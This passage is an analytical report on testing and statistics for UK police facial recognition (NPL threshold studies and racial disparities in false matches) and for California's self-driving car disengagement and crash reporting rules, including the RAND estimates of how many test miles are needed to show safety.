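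At the default threshold of 0.60, and with settings that let the software accept poorer views of a face, it identified 89% of people on the watchlist (the TPIR) and falsely matched 0.30% of people not on it (the FPIR). A passer-by would face a much lower risk of a false match, because real watchlists are shorter than the one in the test. Mansfield estimated about one false alert per 6,000 people for a watchlist of 10,000, and one per 60,000 for a watchlist of 1,000. He judged the system equitable between ethnic groups and between men and women at 0.60 and above, and advised police to avoid lower thresholds where possible. At 0.56, with a watchlist of 10,000, he estimated one false alert per 920 Black women and one per 5,800 white men.

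The TPIR at the default threshold also varied, from 83% for Black women to 90% for everybody else. The p-value was 0.051, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 5.1% of the time if the groups did not differ. The laboratory's limit was 5%, so it counted the difference as not significant. It had run many such tests, and one result this close to the limit is weak evidence for or against a real difference.

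### What a result of zero can show

At a threshold of 0.64 there were no false positives in any group, so the laboratory found no variation in the FPIR. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the FPIR is 3/4,000, or 0.075%, if all the walks were independent. For a watchlist of 10,000 that comes to about one false alert in 24,000, close to the limit Mansfield published.

But each volunteer made about ten walks, so the results were clustered. In the worst case, the test would contain only 405 independent results, and the upper bound would be one false alert in about 2,400. For the 111 Black volunteers alone, the upper bound would be between one in 6,600, if every walk counted separately, and one in 660, if each person counted only once. The results at 0.60 suggest a bound between these two, since seven people accounted for 12 false positives with the relaxed settings.

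Finding no false positives in any group therefore rules out high error rates but not large differences between low ones. Suppose the true FPIR with the long watchlist was 0.1% for Black volunteers and 0.01% for white volunteers. Even if the walks were independent, the laboratory would have had a better than one in four chance of seeing no false positives in either group and so missing the tenfold difference.

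Its result at 0.60 is also less reassuring than "not statistically significant" suggests. None of the seven people wrongly matched with the relaxed settings was white, although white people made up 42% of the volunteers. If the software were equally likely to wrongly match any volunteer, the chance of that would be about 2%. This calculation favours the critics' case because the comparison was chosen after the results were known, but NIST's 2019 study had already given good reason to expect the same pattern.

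The laboratory's better defence is that differences between very low rates may have no practical effect. A group with one false alert in 50,000 walks past the camera has ten times the rate of a group with one in 500,000, but hardly anyone in either group will ever be stopped by mistake. Mansfield did write that if police choose settings that produce more false alerts, those alerts are likely to fall disproportionately on Black and Asian people.

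### A threshold raised and lowered again

The National Physical Laboratory tested the Police National Database's Cognitec face recognition software in October 2025. With no threshold, the software returned the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the test database of about 180,000 photographs, to see how often a threshold would exclude every wrong candidate.

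| Match threshold | TPIR, all | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black people was nearly 140 times the rate for white people. That ratio is unreliable because the rate for white people is probably based on a single person, and at 0.70 the ratio was only about four. Still, the difference is much too large to be due to chance. At the very high threshold of 0.90, the software also found people who were in the database at unequal rates: 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

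On these photographs 0.85 looks like a good compromise, but the national database is far larger than the test set. Fussey and Murray cite evidence to Parliament that it already held 12.5 million searchable images in 2018, about 70 times as many. If false positives grew in proportion to database size, the overall rate at 0.85 would rise from 0.2% to roughly 14%. The increase for each group would depend on who is in the database, which does not contain equal numbers of Black women and white men.

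Police raised the threshold to reduce the bias. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a journalism unit, reported that the share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, and that police reversed the change after forces complained that they were losing leads. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, complained that nobody had told it about the bias.

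The fall from 56% to 14% has two possible explanations. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only 8% of the correct matches. If police searches worked in the same way, most of the lost leads must have pointed to the wrong people, and losing them would have done little harm. Alternatively, real police images may be so much worse than the laboratory's photographs that correct matches score poorly too. The forces' complaint would then have been justified, but the laboratory's accuracy figures would not describe their searches. The percentages alone don't show how many offenders the higher threshold would have missed, but police could have investigated by checking a sample of the lost leads against solved cases.

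Some evidence supports the second explanation. The laboratory's photographers usually took another picture if the first was blurred or the person's eyes were shut. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage of an official inspection, some police users were searching with blurred images or images containing several faces.

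The police, like the industry, respond that officers must check every match. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know this and treated results as evidence, while others made too few enquiries before acting. A false match can make anyone whose photograph is in the database a suspect. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, describe a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after the software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

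The National Physical Laboratory argued that the mix of people whom police search for can affect the outcome more than bias in the software does. It estimated who would come top of the list, wrongly, if police searched for people in proportion to arrests at a threshold of 0.70. White men would be the largest group, at 29%, which seems to support the argument. But they make up 69% of those arrests. Black women make up 1% of the arrests and would be 9% of the wrong people returned. (The laboratory's database had equal numbers from each group, so the share of Black women would be lower in the real one.)

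### One set of faces for several products

The laboratory has repeatedly reused the volunteers from 2022. Its test of the Cognitec software used 401 of them, as did the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which covers the live software used by Essex Police. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) also ran Idemia's software on the same dataset, for a national face-matching service that the Home Office is setting up.

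Reusing the same material addresses the objection that different products faced different material. Corsight's software at a threshold of 55 and NEC's at 0.60 both had a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of about 89% on the same people, in the same streets and light, but Corsight's produced seven false alerts and NEC's produced 12. Reuse also costs little, and the volunteers had agreed to it.

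However, testing more products on these people does not make the sample any larger. Corsight's seven false alerts came from three volunteers, and the rates published for each group imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. If the laboratory had not recruited her, the rate for Black women at that threshold would have been zero. Anything unusual about her face could affect the result for every product tested on this dataset, and readers could mistake repeated tests of one person for separate findings.

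The 2026 test also introduced a numerical limit, which the earlier disputes lacked. The College of Policing, which issues professional guidance, suggests that a live system should wrongly flag fewer than one person in 1,000 in most operations. The laboratory would now call a system inequitable if the groups differed significantly and the worst-affected group exceeded that limit. At a threshold of 50, Black women would have about one false alert in 375 walks with a watchlist of 18,000, and about one in 3,750 with a watchlist of 1,800. The software therefore failed with the longer list and passed with the shorter one, so a force that lengthens its watchlist may make its system unfair.

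At a setting of 55, the laboratory judged the software equitable because the differences were not significant. With 18,000 people on the list, the estimated rate for Black women was one in 1,200, just within the limit. One more false alert from the same woman would have raised it to one in 1,000. Because the verdict depends so heavily on one volunteer, it needs to be confirmed with other people.

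Essex Police had commissioned such a test. University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past the force's cameras in Chelmsford, and Wilding and Booth report that the system recognised only about half of those on the watchlist. The laboratory's figure for the same technology was 89%. The laboratory's volunteers walked past on bright days in 2022, and it compared them with photographs taken the same day. Those conditions, or differences in the cameras and their position, may explain part of the gap. A force that relied on the stored video would have greatly overestimated how many wanted people its own cameras could find.

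The Cambridge researchers also found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black people than other people. The laboratory found a similar pattern, with a TPIR of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, but the difference was not significant. Four of the six people the system misidentified in Chelmsford were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If everyone had the same risk of being misidentified, four or more of the six would be Black only about 4% of the time, and the researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation.

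### How police chose a setting

Essex Police paused its deployments after the Cambridge study and resumed them with the threshold at 55. According to its *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force consulted the police chief scientific adviser, who advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need, and against going above 55 because the cameras might miss dangerous offenders. Lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would find 1.7% more of the wanted people who walked past, but he did not think this necessarily justified a 0.23% rise in false alarms.

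Suppose 100,000 people pass the cameras and 30 of them are on a watchlist of 18,000 names. (The adviser's 0.23% comes from the test with 180,000 names, so it falls to 0.023% here.) Based on the test figures, lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would find about 0.5 more wanted people on average and produce 23 more false alerts, or about 45 for each extra person found. Raising it to 60 would miss about 0.8 more wanted people and avoid 12 false alerts, or about 15 for each extra person missed. On these assumptions, a force that stays at 55 treats finding one wanted person as worth more than 15 false alerts but fewer than 45.

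Some people would accept that many false alerts to catch a murder suspect but not to catch somebody who missed a court date. It also matters who is wrongly flagged. The scientific adviser can calculate the rates, but he has no special authority to decide how many innocent people may be flagged for each arrest. Nobody has stated an acceptable number, so neither Black residents nor anyone else can object to it.

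Essex Police told the public that neither study had found evidence that the software disproportionately misidentified people. That is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge finding about the six misidentified people. The force's claim that false alerts were rare in both studies is better supported. It also consulted an independent ethics committee, which advised it not to favour one report over the other. Essex had been using the cameras since August 2024. Big Brother Watch replied that the tests had come too late, after the cameras had scanned 2.5 million faces, and accused the force of taking the supplier's claims at face value. The supplier says it has since changed the software to reduce the disparity, so a force that adopts the new version cannot assume that either set of results still applies.

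### False alerts on the street

Recent deployments have had far fewer false alerts than one would expect from the laboratory's headline figure. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the annual figure for London. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* gives the count for fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, and Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) covers a trial by London's rail police.

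| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 7 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 1 in 470,000 |
| London rail trial, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 in 500,000 |

If one passer-by in 6,000 had triggered a false alert, the Metropolitan Police would have recorded about 500 in the year to September 2025, fifty times as many as it did. A higher threshold and shorter watchlists could explain much of the difference. Scans of millions of passers-by are now better evidence about false alerts than tests on 401 volunteers, at least for the average person.

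The change also weakens Big Brother Watch's objection about denominators. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from live deployments in the same period. If each arrest followed a correct alert, the share of alerts that were false, which is the measure critics prefer, fell from seven in eight at Oxford Circus in 2020 to at most about 1%.

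Street counts can't show how many wanted people the cameras missed. Only a test with known participants can measure that, and the two tests of Corsight's software produced results as far apart as 89% and about half. The counts also depend on police discovering their mistakes, which is hardest when officers dismiss an alert without checking who the person is.

Low false alert rates do not remove the concern about race. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. In the dispute over captions, critics had used a small sample to attack a favourable result. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on how many of the people scanned were Black. If 40% were, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance only about 1% of the time. If half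 were, the figure would be about 5%. The police reply therefore works only if close to half of the people passing the cameras were Black. The Cambridge and laboratory tests also suggest a racial imbalance, so it is no longer reasonable to judge each small sample in isolation.

The police add that none of the ten false alerts led to an arrest. An innocent person may still find it humiliating to be stopped and questioned in public.

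Civil liberties groups now put more weight on objections that better software would not resolve. Big Brother Watch complains in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest, and that the police treat millions of innocent people as suspects. The first complaint is about who belongs on a watchlist, since a person the system identifies correctly may still have no good reason to be on it. The second would apply even if the system never made a mistake.

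The evidence of benefits is mixed. The rail trial produced only one false alert, but it cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the Croydon cameras with 173 arrests and notes that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before. Without a similar area that had no cameras for comparison, nobody can tell how much of that fall the cameras caused. Big Brother Watch cites a Cambridge study that found no noticeable effect on crime from the deployments in Essex.

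In the same announcement, the Home Office promised a law specifically on police face recognition, a watchdog that could seek court injunctions against forces, and independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. The Home Office described a new algorithm for retrospective searches, due from 2027, as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". A test on 401 people could show only that any bias was small, not that there was none. The announcement set no limit on errors or on differences between groups. The existing guideline of one false alert in 1,000 will hardly constrain the police if the government adopts it, because the Metropolitan Police could have had 3,000 false alerts in the year to September 2025 and still met it.

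## California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for self-driving cars, required companies to count certain events, called disengagements, during their own driving on public roads and report them once a year. The DMV ran no test of its own. The data came from real traffic, so nobody could dismiss them as laboratory results. But each company chose its roads, instructed its drivers and decided which events to count. This left the reports very open to the objection that different systems had faced different tests.

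### What companies had to count

A disengagement was, roughly, an occasion when the car stopped driving itself when it should not have needed to. *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for legislators, gives the legal definition. For a car with a test driver, companies had to report each time the autonomous mode switched off because of a detected failure in the technology, or because safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. For a car without a driver, they had to report a deactivation if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. Companies did not have to report a test driver taking the wheel to pull into a petrol station.

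The duty applied to every company with a testing permit. By June 2026, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six had permits to test without one. Companies did not have to report driving on private roads or in other states, or any simulation, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They could also leave out systems below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, which only assist a human driver. (A Level 3 car drives itself but needs a person ready to take over, while Levels 4 and 5 need nobody.)

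The largest omission was commercial service. A company needs a deployment permit to carry paying passengers without a driver, and driving under that permit was exempt from disengagement reporting. Waymo, which runs such a service, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. All companies together drove a little over 9 million test miles in the last reporting year, from December 2024 to November 2025, including 4.192 million with no driver in the car.

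### From 646 miles to 60,682

The press and campaigners usually divided each company's test miles by its disengagements. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, by a US consumer group, gives these figures for three of the companies:

| Company and reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
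| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |

Zoox's figure was 94 times Nuro's. Companies' results had also differed widely in an earlier year, when The Robot Report found that Nissan's cars disengaged every 208 miles and Mercedes' almost every mile.

Chance does not explain these gaps. If disengagements are independent of one another, the 95% confidence interval is about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement for Zoox, based on 20 events, and about 17,000 to 22,000 for Waymo, based on 174. The intervals do not overlap, so small samples are a minor concern here, though they were a serious problem for the caption studies. It is much less clear that miles per disengagement measures safety, or that it measures the same thing at both companies.

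The DMV warned against ranking companies. Its announcement of the last reports said they were meant to give insight into each permit holder's operations and were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". That is an odd position for a regulator that asked every company for the same statistic and released all the answers together. Anyone with the files could divide miles driven by disengagements in a few minutes, so the warning was unlikely to prevent comparisons.

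### Two identical fleets, ten times apart

Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 test miles in identical cars with identical software, so the cars would be equally safe on the same road. Now and then a car meets an awkward situation, such as a lorry parked across a lane or a cyclist changing direction.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Wide and suburban | Busy city centre |
| Awkward situations | 100 | 200 |
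| Instruction to drivers | Take over if a collision looks likely | Take over if in doubt |
| Share of situations in which they do | 20% | 50% |
| Takeovers | 20 | 100 |
| Company's rule for counting | Only if staff later judge that safety required it | Every takeover |
| Disengagements reported | 10 | 100 |
| Miles per disengagement | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The difference in roads accounts for a factor of two, the difference in instructions for a factor of 2.5, and the difference in counting rules for another factor of two. Multiplied together, these make Fleet A look ten times as good as Fleet B, even though their cars perform equally well.

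A regulator could partly correct for differences in the roads where companies tested. The reports described where and under what conditions disengagements happened, but an analyst would also need all the miles, including those without disengagements, broken down by difficulty. Differences in drivers' instructions are harder to correct for, because a cautious company and a company with poor software can both have many takeovers.

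To apply the counting rule, a company has to decide whether safety required a takeover, which means estimating what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. The company can replay the event in simulation, but it is then relying on its own model of the car to justify not counting the takeover. The Robot Report noted that each company was left to decide what counted as a disengagement.

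The gap between Zoox and Nuro is a factor of 94, well above ten, so some of it may well reflect better driving. But the distortion could also exceed a factor of ten, and the reports provide no way to separate it from differences in driving ability. Differences in roads and instructions alone could easily explain the threefold gap between Zoox and Waymo.

### Reasons to report less

A company can report fewer disengagements by improving its software, but also by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is dangerous. Suppose the software would handle 99 of 100 doubtful situations and crash in the other one. A driver who took over every time would record 100 disengagements and avoid the crash, while a driver who never took over would record none and crash. Companies therefore have an incentive to discourage takeovers, and it is strongest just before they have to show their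 results to investors or partners. It is impossible to tell from the published figures whether any company has told its drivers to wait longer.

Companies can also improve the figure by classifying fewer takeovers as disengagements, with little risk of getting caught. The DMV could easily see when a company filed nothing, and it moved to suspend Pegasus Technology Holdings' permit for that reason, according to The Robot Report. But a report that omits half the events looks like a report from a company with few disengagements. Unlike a crash, a takeover usually has no witnesses outside the car, and the evidence is in the company's own logs.

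Companies may be tempted to withhold information even when there are witnesses. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, then a leading self-driving car company. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video before it showed the dragging. The case concerns a crash, not a disengagement, but a regulator that depends on companies for the facts should plan for the possibility that they will withhold information.

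A company's reported miles per disengagement could also fall because some of its cars had become good enough to deploy. Suppose a company tests a mature fleet that disengages once in 50,000 miles and a new one that disengages once in 5,000, and each drives a million miles. It reports 220 disengagements in two million miles, or one in about 9,100. The next year the mature fleet moves to a deployment permit and no longer appears in the reports. The company now reports one disengagement in 5,000 miles, so its record appears much worse, though every car drives as well as before.

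Something like this may have happened to Waymo. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, gave its 2020 figure as 29,945 miles per disengagement, over 50% higher than in 2025. Waymo's technology probably didn't deteriorate over those five years, since the company built up a large driverless service in that time. More likely, the cars still in the testing category were newer or were attempting harder tasks. Its drivers may also have become more cautious. A reader who took the figures at face value would have concluded that the company's technology had got worse.

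### Three complaints that point in different directions

By 2020 the companies were openly questioning the value of the data (Claims Journal, 2020). When the DMV rewrote its rules in 2025, the industry collectively opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting and argued that other measures were more directly connected with safety. Companies mainly objected that the reports captured too much, including routine and precautionary takeovers. They had an obvious interest in making this objection, and they also used the statistic when it favoured them. Waymo, for example, had publicised its improvement from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019).

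Robohub, a website for the robotics research community, called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams reported different things. Reporting fewer events would not have made the reports consistent, because companies would still have needed a common rule for what to count and somebody to check that they followed it.

Safety advocates and city officials wanted more information. Consumer Watchdog treated Nuro's figure of 646 miles as evidence that its cars were not ready for Uber's planned robotaxi service, and cited a RAND estimate that companies would need hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate safety. The group was comparing companies, which the DMV had warned against. The drop from Nuro's 2024 figure was better evidence for the group's case, although a harder route or a new vehicle could also have caused it.

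In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority asked the state's utilities regulator to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. It listed emergency calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic, sometimes for hours, and thought that the public reported only a fraction of such stops. A car blocking a street affects residents, bus passengers and ambulance crews, but disengagement reports were a poor guide to how often this happened. According to the background paper for legislators, the DMV learned of these stops only through social media and the news.

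### The case for keeping a flawed record

Claims Journal said in 2020 that the California figures were the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. Without them, people would have had only what companies chose to announce. The reporting requirement forced every company testing in California to disclose how far it had driven and at least some of its failures. It also produced more than a decade of data.

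Some uses of that series were reasonable. Even without a precise definition of a disengagement, it is clear that a company whose cars disengage almost every mile is at an early stage. A sharp change within one company is also worth asking about, because its definition and its drivers' instructions probably change less from year to year than they differ between companies. For example, Nuro's disengagement rate more than tripled in a year. That gives the DMV, Uber and the public a good reason to ask what happened, though it does not prove that Nuro's software got worse.

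The record could therefore lead readers to questions that they could not answer from it. That is more a reason to publish it with better definitions, or alongside other measures, than to leave it as it was. The DMV could also have required companies to report on both the old and the new basis for a year, so that people could link the two series.

### The rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted new regulations that abolished the disengagement reports, a change that Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* traces to a draft from December 2025. Companies must instead report each "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure" after which a test driver took over.

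The phrase comes from an engineering standard, and the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) defines its parts. The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, braking, signalling and watching the road, but not choosing the destination. A relevant system failure is a malfunction in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle that prevents the driving system from reliably performing its part of that task on a sustained basis. The definition includes cases where the system's performance is only "degraded or inhibited".

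The California DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It wanted data on performance problems, not on operational decisions or cautious safety practices. It attributed the proposal to "stakeholders" who hoped to avoid burdensome overreporting of routine events, and it agreed with the industry that disengagements included voluntary ones.

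Part of that explanation is hard to reconcile with the old law. The DMV described the former duty as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the legal definition covered only failures of the technology and takeovers that safety required. If companies were reporting routine takeovers, they were reporting more than the law required, and the DMV could have told them to stop. Given the mismatch between the DMV's description and its own regulation, it is not surprising that companies also disagreed about what counted.

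The new rules impose several other duties. The start dates below are based on the adopted text, which the California DMV published separately for testing and deployment.

| Data | Who reports | How often | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures followed by a takeover | Companies testing with a driver | Monthly | 26 August 2026 |
| Immobilizations | Companies testing without a driver | Monthly | 26 August 2026 |
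| Miles driven | All companies testing | Monthly | 26 August 2026 |
| Hard braking | All companies testing | Monthly | 26 August 2026 |
| Police notices of traffic violations | All companies | Within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | 1 July 2026 |
| Crashes | All companies | On the federal timetable | 28 April 2026 |
| Miles, with immobilizations (Levels 4 and 5) or system failures (Level 3) | Companies with deployment permits | Quarterly | First report due 30 September 2026 |

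An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either in person or remotely. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

The 120-day delay for most of the testing data gave companies time to prepare, according to the California DMV's *DMV Opens Second 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty* (2026). It also appears to have left a gap in reporting, because the last disengagement reports ended in November 2025 and the duty to report system failures began nearly nine months later. Takeovers during that gap seem to fall under neither reporting requirement, unless a company has to disclose them in a permit application.

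### Whether less depends on companies' judgement

Most of the new data should be comparable across companies. A car's own sensors can establish whether it braked hard enough to be reported, so two companies that apply the threshold honestly should get the same result. Miles are simple to log, and police officers, not companies, decide whether to issue a notice of a violation. Standard electronic templates should also make the reports easier to compare.

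The measure that actually replaced disengagements is less of an improvement. Suppose ten of Fleet B's 100 takeovers followed a dead sensor or a software crash, and the other 90 followed poor decisions by software that was running normally, such as edging too close to a cyclist. One company might count only the ten as malfunctions. Another might report all 100, on the grounds that software that keeps making poor decisions is not driving reliably. Both could defend their reading of the definition, and their figures would again differ tenfold.

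The list of causes that companies must choose from includes the weather and the actions of other road users, which suggests that the DMV intends the broader reading. But the definition begins with a malfunction, and a company with a permit at stake will be tempted by the narrower reading. That would leave out many of the most informative events, such as a car confidently misjudging a cyclist without giving any warning. A frozen computer is comparatively easy to detect, and engineers can design a car to stop safely when it happens.

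One clear advantage of the new measure is that a test driver who takes over as a precaution, when nothing has malfunctioned, doesn't add to the company's total, so the company has less reason to discourage caution. The adopted text also closes a loophole by requiring companies to report every system failure, even if a simulation predicts that the car would have passed safely.

The DMV can now demand sensor data and camera footage from up to 30 seconds before a system failure. This power is useful, but the DMV will mostly use it to examine events that companies have already reported. To catch under-reporting, it would have to look at the takeovers that a company left out. It could require companies to log every takeover automatically, however trivial, and then check how they had classified a random sample. The total would be a poor measure of safety, but it would be hard to manipulate, and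 the check would show whether companies were applying the definition in the same way.

The incentive to under-report may have grown, because a company's own count of its failures now feeds directly into the decision on its deployment permit. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, an applicant must submit its braking events from the previous 12 months, along with system failures for a Level 3 car or immobilizations for a car that needs no driver. The DMV must be satisfied that the car poses no unreasonable risk, but it has set no maximum rate for any of these events. Most companies must also complete at least 50,000 test miles at each stage, which is too few to reveal rare faults. By the rule of three, a company with no system failures over that distance could still have one every 17,000 miles or so.

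Even the braking threshold could affect how the cars behave. A hard stop may be the correct response to a child running into the road, or a fault triggered by a shadow that can cause a rear-end collision. Companies must state what the car detected, correctly or not, which helps to distinguish the two, but the DMV dropped a plan to require a full explanation of each event. If readers rank companies by the number of hard stops alone, companies will have a reason to make their cars brake more gently, even when they should brake hard.

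The biggest improvement is that driverless commercial services must now report their miles and immobilizations, which the old system did not cover. They do not have to report hard braking, however, so that measure leaves out the cars that carry most passengers.

### The June hearing and Senate Bill 1246

The state Assembly held an informational hearing on the new rules, with no vote, on 8 June 2026. The background paper pointed out weaknesses in the police notices. A company that receives a notice after a traffic stop has to forward it to the DMV itself, and the paper found no clear way for police to check that it has done so. The rules also specify no penalty for a notice, whereas a human driver would face a fine and could eventually lose their licence.

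The paper also described a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Disengagement reports would not have covered these stops, because the service was commercial. The new immobilization reports might not capture all of them either. The cars eventually completed their trips, and a car that blocks a junction for half an hour and then drives away by itself may not meet the definition of an immobilization.

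Senate Bill 1246 deals more directly with such events. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to the SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the data that companies will have to keep and send to the DMV every quarter include obstructions as well as immobilizations, responses to failures that affect a whole fleet, and how long technicians take to reach a stranded car. The DMV will have to publish summary statistics, whereas the reporting sections of the April rules require no regular publication. Those sections let companies mark information as confidential and provide only that a redacted version may be open to disclosure under the state's public records law.

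Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) argued in April that the bill would upset two years of work on the DMV's rules and impose arbitrary requirements, including one that technicians respond within ten minutes regardless of traffic. The version that became law instead requires the DMV to set reasonable response times by July 2028. More broadly, the think tank advised seeing how the new rules worked before adding to them. The delayed start allows nearly two years for that, but San Francisco officials will have to wait that long for data they have wanted since 2023.

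The law adds fines of up to $10,000 for a car that blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after emergency officials ask for a technician. The city should have its own record of that request to compare with the company's, which is useful because fines usually strengthen the incentive to hide an event.

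## Crash records and how many miles are enough

A crash is the harm people want to avoid, while a disengagement matters mainly as a sign that a crash might have happened. Crashes are also harder to leave out of the record, because they often lead to a police report or an insurance claim. But they are rare, so sample size, a minor concern with disengagements, becomes the main problem. Americans drive about 92 million miles for every road death.

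### The RAND calculation

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as people. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If the cars kill nobody, the rule of three gives the distance at which the upper bound on their death rate falls to the human rate:

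3/n = 1.09/100,000,000

n ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles needed to assess a fatality rate. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so assessing their rates takes fewer miles. More ambitious aims require far more.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
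|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row assumes a perfect record. For the second, a tester needs to observe about 96 events, because the relative uncertainty of a count x is roughly 1.96/√x, which equals 0.2 when x is 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The third row comes from a formula for comparing two rates:

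n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁))²

Here λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the cars' true rate. The figure 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Because the difference between the rates is squared, small improvements take far more miles to prove. If the cars caused 5% fewer deaths instead of 20% fewer, proving it would take 215 billion miles.

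Large improvements take far fewer miles to prove, which people who quote the RAND figures often overlook. If the cars' true death rate were 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles would give a better than four in five chance of proving that they were safer. This figure comes from an exact calculation, because the formula is unreliable for so few events.

California requires most companies to complete 50,000 test miles at each stage. RAND's minimum is 32 times that distance for reported crashes and 5,500 times for deaths. Human drivers average about a tenth of a reported crash per 50,000 miles, so a car no better than an average driver would have roughly a nine in ten chance of completing the required miles without a reported crash. Testing over that distance may reveal a very bad system, but it can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

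Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving before release. They recommended running pilot schemes and revising regulations as evidence came in. Most driverless miles have come from commercial service, so the best evidence on safety arrived after regulators had allowed the cars on the road. Passengers and other road users bore the risk while that evidence accumulated.

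### The federal order on crash reports

The main US record of crashes comes from an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It requires named companies to report crashes on public roads if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, so a company must still report a crash if the system handed control back just before impact.

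Companies have five days to report a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For systems at Level 3 and above, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies with these higher-level systems must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they have to report only if their car was the sole vehicle involved or struck something. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

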